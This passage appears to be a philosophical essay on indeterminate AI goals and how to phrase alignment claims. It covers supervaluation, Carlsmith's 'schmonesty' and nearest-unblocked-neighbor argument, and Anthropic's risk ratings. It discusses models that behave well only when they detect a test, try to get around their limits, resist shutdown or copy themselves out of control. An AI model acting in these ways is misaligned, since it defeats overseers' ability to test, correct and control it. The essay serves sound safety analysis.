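The engineer can still use supervaluation to reason about her agent while its goal is unsettled. Bas van Fraassen devised the method in the 1960s for sentences with names that refer to nothing, and Kit Fine applied it to vague words in 1975. A sentence counts as true if it is true on every admissible interpretation, false if it is false on every one, and neither if it is true on some and false on others.

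Suppose that exactly two interpretations of the agent are admissible.

| Sentence | GREEN with mistakes | SWITCH without mistakes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wants green, whatever the size of the grid. | true | false | neither |
| It has one of these two goals. | true | true | true |
| Its goal is CORNER. | false | false | false |
| It heads for green on every grid up to 10 by 10. | true | true | true |
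| Its run to the corner on a 12 by 12 grid was a mistake. | true | false | neither |
| If that run was a mistake, its goal is GREEN. | true | true | true |

"It has one of these two goals" is true even though neither "its goal is GREEN" nor "its goal is SWITCH" is true. People make similarly odd-sounding claims about a patch of paint on the border between red and orange. The last row rules out taking the goal from one column and the verdict on the run from the other, so it is false that the agent wanted SWITCH and made a mistake.

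Supervaluation can also mislead. "There is exactly one goal that this agent has" is true in both columns, so it counts as true. A developer could therefore truthfully say that a system has a single goal even when no fact settles which goal it is. Anyone who hears this should ask the developer to name the goal.

The results also depend on which interpretations we admit. Suppose we added an interpretation on which the agent wants the corner everywhere and chases green on small grids by mistake. Then "it has one of these two goals" and "its goal is not CORNER" would no longer be true. The sentence about where the agent heads on small grids would be unaffected, because reinterpreting an agent doesn't change where it goes.

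### Four claims in place of one

If the designers wanted GREEN, "the agent is aligned" is true in one column and false in the other, so overall it is neither true nor false. The engineer could say at least four other things.

A researcher could describe behavior over a stated range, for example, that an agent goes to the green square on every grid up to 10 by 10. Anyone can check this claim without settling what the agent's goal is. She can also estimate an upper limit on the failure rate. Suppose a system passes 2,000 scenarios drawn at random from the stated range. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of no failures would be (1 − p)²⁰⁰⁰, which is below 5 percent when p is more than about 0.15 percent. She can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is no higher than that. But this still allows 1,500 failures in a million uses, and it holds only for uses that resemble the sample.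 The behavioral claim also doesn't explain why the agent acts as it does, so it is little help in predicting what the agent will do on a new kind of grid.

Alternatively, she could make a claim that is true on every admissible interpretation. Both interpretations give the agent a goal that favors the green square on small grids, so she can say that it wants to reach the square there. This tells a client more than the behavioral claim does. If the firm gave the agent a faster robot or a tool for opening doors, we would expect it, on both interpretations, to use them to get to green. But she needs a complete list of admissible interpretations, and nobody has one for a language model. "It means no harm" would also not be true if even one interpretation on the list gave the agent a hostile goal. That seems like the right standard for reassurance, but a warning should require less. A cautious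 engineer could take Lewis's more daring option and attribute a dangerous goal if at least one of the tied interpretations assigns it.

A third option is to describe mechanisms and the effects of altering them. For this agent, she could report that the same weights produce both behaviors, and that every edit that stopped the runs to the corner also disrupted its pursuit of green on small grids. *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding* (2025) argues that intervening on a network's internals can reveal deceptive or misaligned reasoning that behavioral methods may overlook. It acknowledges that such interventions are hard to scale and that a network's representations may not match human concepts.

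A claim about a mechanism doesn't have to mention goals. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes an example that Anthropic reported in February 2026. When researchers inhibited the model's internal representations of being evaluated, some kinds of misaligned behavior became modestly more common. Someone had to label those representations, and the label could be wrong, but the edit still increased the bad behavior, which would be a reason for concern under any label. However, a list of such results doesn't establish that a model is aligned until someone specifies which behaviors matter.

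The last option keeps the language of wanting but redefines it. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers describes language models as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Roughly, a system quasi-desires something if people can interpret its behavior as showing a desire for it. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes Chalmers's explanation that he takes this definition word for word from the interpretivist theory of ordinary beliefs and desires, but uses it only to stipulate what the "quasi" terms mean. Congdon finds these terms useful for saying that Claude, Anthropic's model, quasi-believes in the importance of animal welfare or quasi-desires to send appreciative emails to famous computer scientists.

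The stipulation lets people talk about a model's motives without first deciding whether it has a mind. The indeterminacy remains, since people can interpret the grid agent as wanting GREEN or as wanting SWITCH. Perhaps it then quasi-desires both, which is consistent because the same behavior can support two interpretations. But this makes "it quasi-desires what we intended" weak reassurance, since it might also quasi-desire something else. The engineer could require the best interpretation instead of any good one, but these two tie, so she would still have to choose between them.

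Chalmers also thinks that the quasi-agent a user talks to is a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than the model or the computer running it. If so, "this model is aligned" is a claim about a huge number of quasi-agents, most of which nobody has encountered. Developers would have to say what share of them quasi-desire the right things, so their claims would again be about rates and ranges.

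The behavioral claim has the most determinate meaning of the four, and most developers should start with it. The claims about mechanisms best support extending it to new situations. Talk of quasi-desires is convenient shorthand for patterns in behavior, much as talk of goals is on Belrose and Pope's reductionist view. It is harmless as long as nobody expects to learn more from it than from the behavior itself.

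### Motives that need not be exact

All these claims would face a serious problem if a system were safe only when its goal was exactly right. Yudkowsky and Soares think something close to this is true. In Carlsmith's summary, they argue that training will leave AI systems with a tangle of strange drives, that the world these systems most want will have almost no value to humans, and that a superintelligent system would get what it most wants.

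Carlsmith, who was about to start a job at Anthropic, accepts that a powerful system that optimized the long-term future for slightly wrong values would make that future nearly worthless. But he thinks developers should instead build systems that follow instructions safely. He argues that the most important motives for this purpose are those that make a system reject actions such as deceiving its users or resisting shutdown, and that these motives can be inexact without causing disaster.

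Carlsmith's example is an AI motivated by "schmonesty", a concept that agrees with honesty throughout training and testing but departs from it in certain other cases. This AI wouldn't necessarily tell dangerous lies. Two honest people would also disagree about some far-fetched cases, and nobody concludes from this that either can't be trusted. Carlsmith compares this to recognizing pictures of cats. A classifier with an odd concept of a cat can still label nearly every new photograph correctly. The concept's oddities would matter much more if someone used it to design the most catlike image possible.

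In an invented example, an AI can choose among four messages, each scored for honesty, schmonesty and usefulness to its task.

| Message | Honesty | Schmonesty | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full report | 0.90 | 0.85 | 6 |
| Short report | 0.80 | 0.88 | 7 |
| Plain lie | 0.10 | 0.15 | 9 |
| Misleading hint | 0.20 | 0.99 | 3 |

An AI that maximizes honesty sends the full report, while one that maximizes schmonesty sends the misleading hint. Suppose instead that each AI rejects messages that score below 0.5 on its own measure and sends the most useful of the rest. Both then send the short report. The hint passes the schmonesty filter, but the short report is more useful.

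But if the hint's usefulness rose from 3 to 8, the schmonest AI would send it and the honest one would not. Carlsmith calls this danger "nearest unblocked neighbor". An AI pursuing an outcome will search for useful plans, and it will find ones that its own filter lets through but a better filter would have blocked. So his argument is strongest for an AI with few options or modest aims, and he says he is more hopeful about systems of intermediate ability.

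It also helps that the worst actions are seldom borderline. Carlsmith observes in an earlier essay, *Giving AIs safe motivations*, that sabotage, copying oneself out of the developer's control and attacking people flagrantly violate most reasonable instructions. Any concept even roughly like honesty or obedience would rule them out.

Carlsmith's argument is about concepts that differ from human ones, but it also applies to indeterminate goals. Suppose no fact settles whether an AI cares about honesty or schmonesty. If the two coincide in the cases it will face, "it won't lie in those cases" is true on both interpretations, as long as the AI reliably acts on its motives. So for systems that filter actions, claims that are true on every admissible goal can still be worth making. For a system that maximizes one score, however, the highest-scoring outcomes under two slightly different interpretations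 may have almost nothing in common.

### A rating for Claude Opus 5.5

Real safety claims rarely take the form "this system is aligned". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on September 22, gives the company's overall assessment that "the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low". In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described the alignment risk of a more capable model, Claude Fable 5, as very low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August raised the rating to "low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, attributes the change to the company's increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

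Most of this rating still makes sense as a claim about behavior. Harm is an outcome, and "low" is a rough estimate of how likely it is. The change from "very low" is also reasonable, since failures in one kind of situation are evidence about how the model will behave in others, whatever goals lay behind them.

The words "from misalignment" are harder to restate without mentioning goals. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards it uses in production, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. A catastrophe that began with such a request would presumably count as misuse. Anthropic could exclude misuse from the rating by counting only harm that nobody had asked for. That would cover most of what people mean by misalignment, but some cases would remain hard to classify, such as an agent that takes a drastic shortcut to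 something its user did ask for.

The behavioral evidence is extensive. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the best scores so far on an automated audit of simulated scenarios, which number roughly 2,000 according to *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026). Anthropic also extended its alignment tests to longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modeled on real incidents, and says the testing "still has limits". In one evaluation, Opus 5.5 tried to get around its assigned limits about 85 percent less often than Opus 5, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (Help Net Security, 2026). Anthropic described every attempt as low in severity and said the model had reported each one itself.

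We can't tell from an 85 percent reduction alone how often the model still tries. The new rate would be 3 percent if Opus 5 had tried in 20 percent of runs, but 0.3 percent if it had tried in 2 percent. The calculation for 2,000 random scenarios also doesn't apply to the audit's scenarios, because they aren't a random sample of what users will ask.

Some of the supporting claims in Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 go beyond behavior, including the claim that the model has no dangerous coherent misaligned goals. If the model's goals are indeterminate, the natural restatement is that no admissible interpretation gives it such a goal. This is a strong claim, but the word "coherent" weakens it, because a model with a patchwork of dispositions and no coherent goals would satisfy it and could still do great damage.

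In the August report, Anthropic instead argues separately that unknown, pervasive severe misalignment is very unlikely and that the expected harm from severe misalignment confined to certain contexts is low. This division still works well when goals are indeterminate. For example, an agent that runs to the corner only on large grids has a fault confined to one context, whether we say its goal is SWITCH or say its goal is GREEN and it makes mistakes.

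A version about mechanisms would consist of results like the one on Opus 4.6's representations of being evaluated. Such results would be especially useful here because the August report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, more tests of the same kind won't reveal this, but suppressing the detection might. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that the card for that earlier model underestimated evaluation awareness. It also argues that many of the evaluators came from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. It concludes that some verdicts were more confident than the methods justified, but not that the model was unsafe.

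Restating the rating in terms of quasi-desires would change little. The audit is direct evidence about what people can interpret Opus 5.5 as wanting in the tested scenarios. It would still be uncertain whether quasi-agents in other conversations want the same things, just as the behavioral version left it uncertain whether the model would behave the same way there.

Anthropic's rating of "low" doesn't depend on the model having one determinate goal. If a critic proved that it had none, Anthropic would have reason to reword a few supporting claims, but not to change the rating. The serious doubts about the rating are about whether the tests resemble the situations the model will encounter and whether it behaves differently when it recognizes a test.

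### Situations nobody has tested

One could object that the behavioral restatement omits what people were worried about. They worried about what a system would do later, with more power or less supervision, rather than in the 2,000 scenarios it had already passed. They talked about its goals because knowing a system's goals is supposed to let us predict that later behavior.

This is a decisive objection to a claim that covers only tested situations, but a claim can cover more than that. "It will not resist being shut down, whether or not anyone is watching" is a claim about behavior, and it covers many cases that nobody has tried. It is true or false even if no fact settles what the system wants, because the weights determine what the system would do (or how likely it would be to do it). The behavioral version can therefore state what people feared, though good evidence for it is hard to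 find.

Knowing an agent's goal helps an engineer predict its behavior in a new situation only if she can learn the goal before that situation arises. If she has to run the agent on a large grid to tell whether its goal is GREEN or SWITCH, she learns the goal only by seeing the behavior she wanted to predict. People can predict one another from their goals mainly because they already know how other people tend to go on in new cases. With an unfamiliar kind of system, the engineer has to get that knowledge from somewhere else.

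Carlsmith proposes experiments in which researchers train systems on one range of safe situations and test them on another, to learn how large a change they can make before instruction-following breaks down. The difference between monitored and unmonitored situations may also be smaller than it sounds. If developers monitor a random share of a system's work and the system can't tell which share, the unmonitored cases look the same to it as the monitored ones, so a lack of monitoring doesn't by itself present it with a new kind of situation.

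Some gaps don't shrink in this way. Carlsmith lists several reasons why a system might behave differently once it really could seize control. For example, the temptation would be greater, and the system would have options it never had in testing. He adds there may be reasons nobody has discovered. He also thinks reliability standards should be radically higher for a system that might destroy the world than for one that sorts pictures of cats, and he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives in systems smarter than people.

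Arvan's point about power still applies here. A developer can't test a system on a random sample of situations in which it could take over, because a single failure could be catastrophic. Any claim about such situations has to rest on safer ones that resemble them, and the developer should say how close the resemblance is. If she can't, she can still make a claim about what the system is able to do. For example, she can block its access to power stations and to the code that trains its successors, and report that she has done so. She can make this claim without a theory of the system's goals, but it is only as reliable as the access restrictions.
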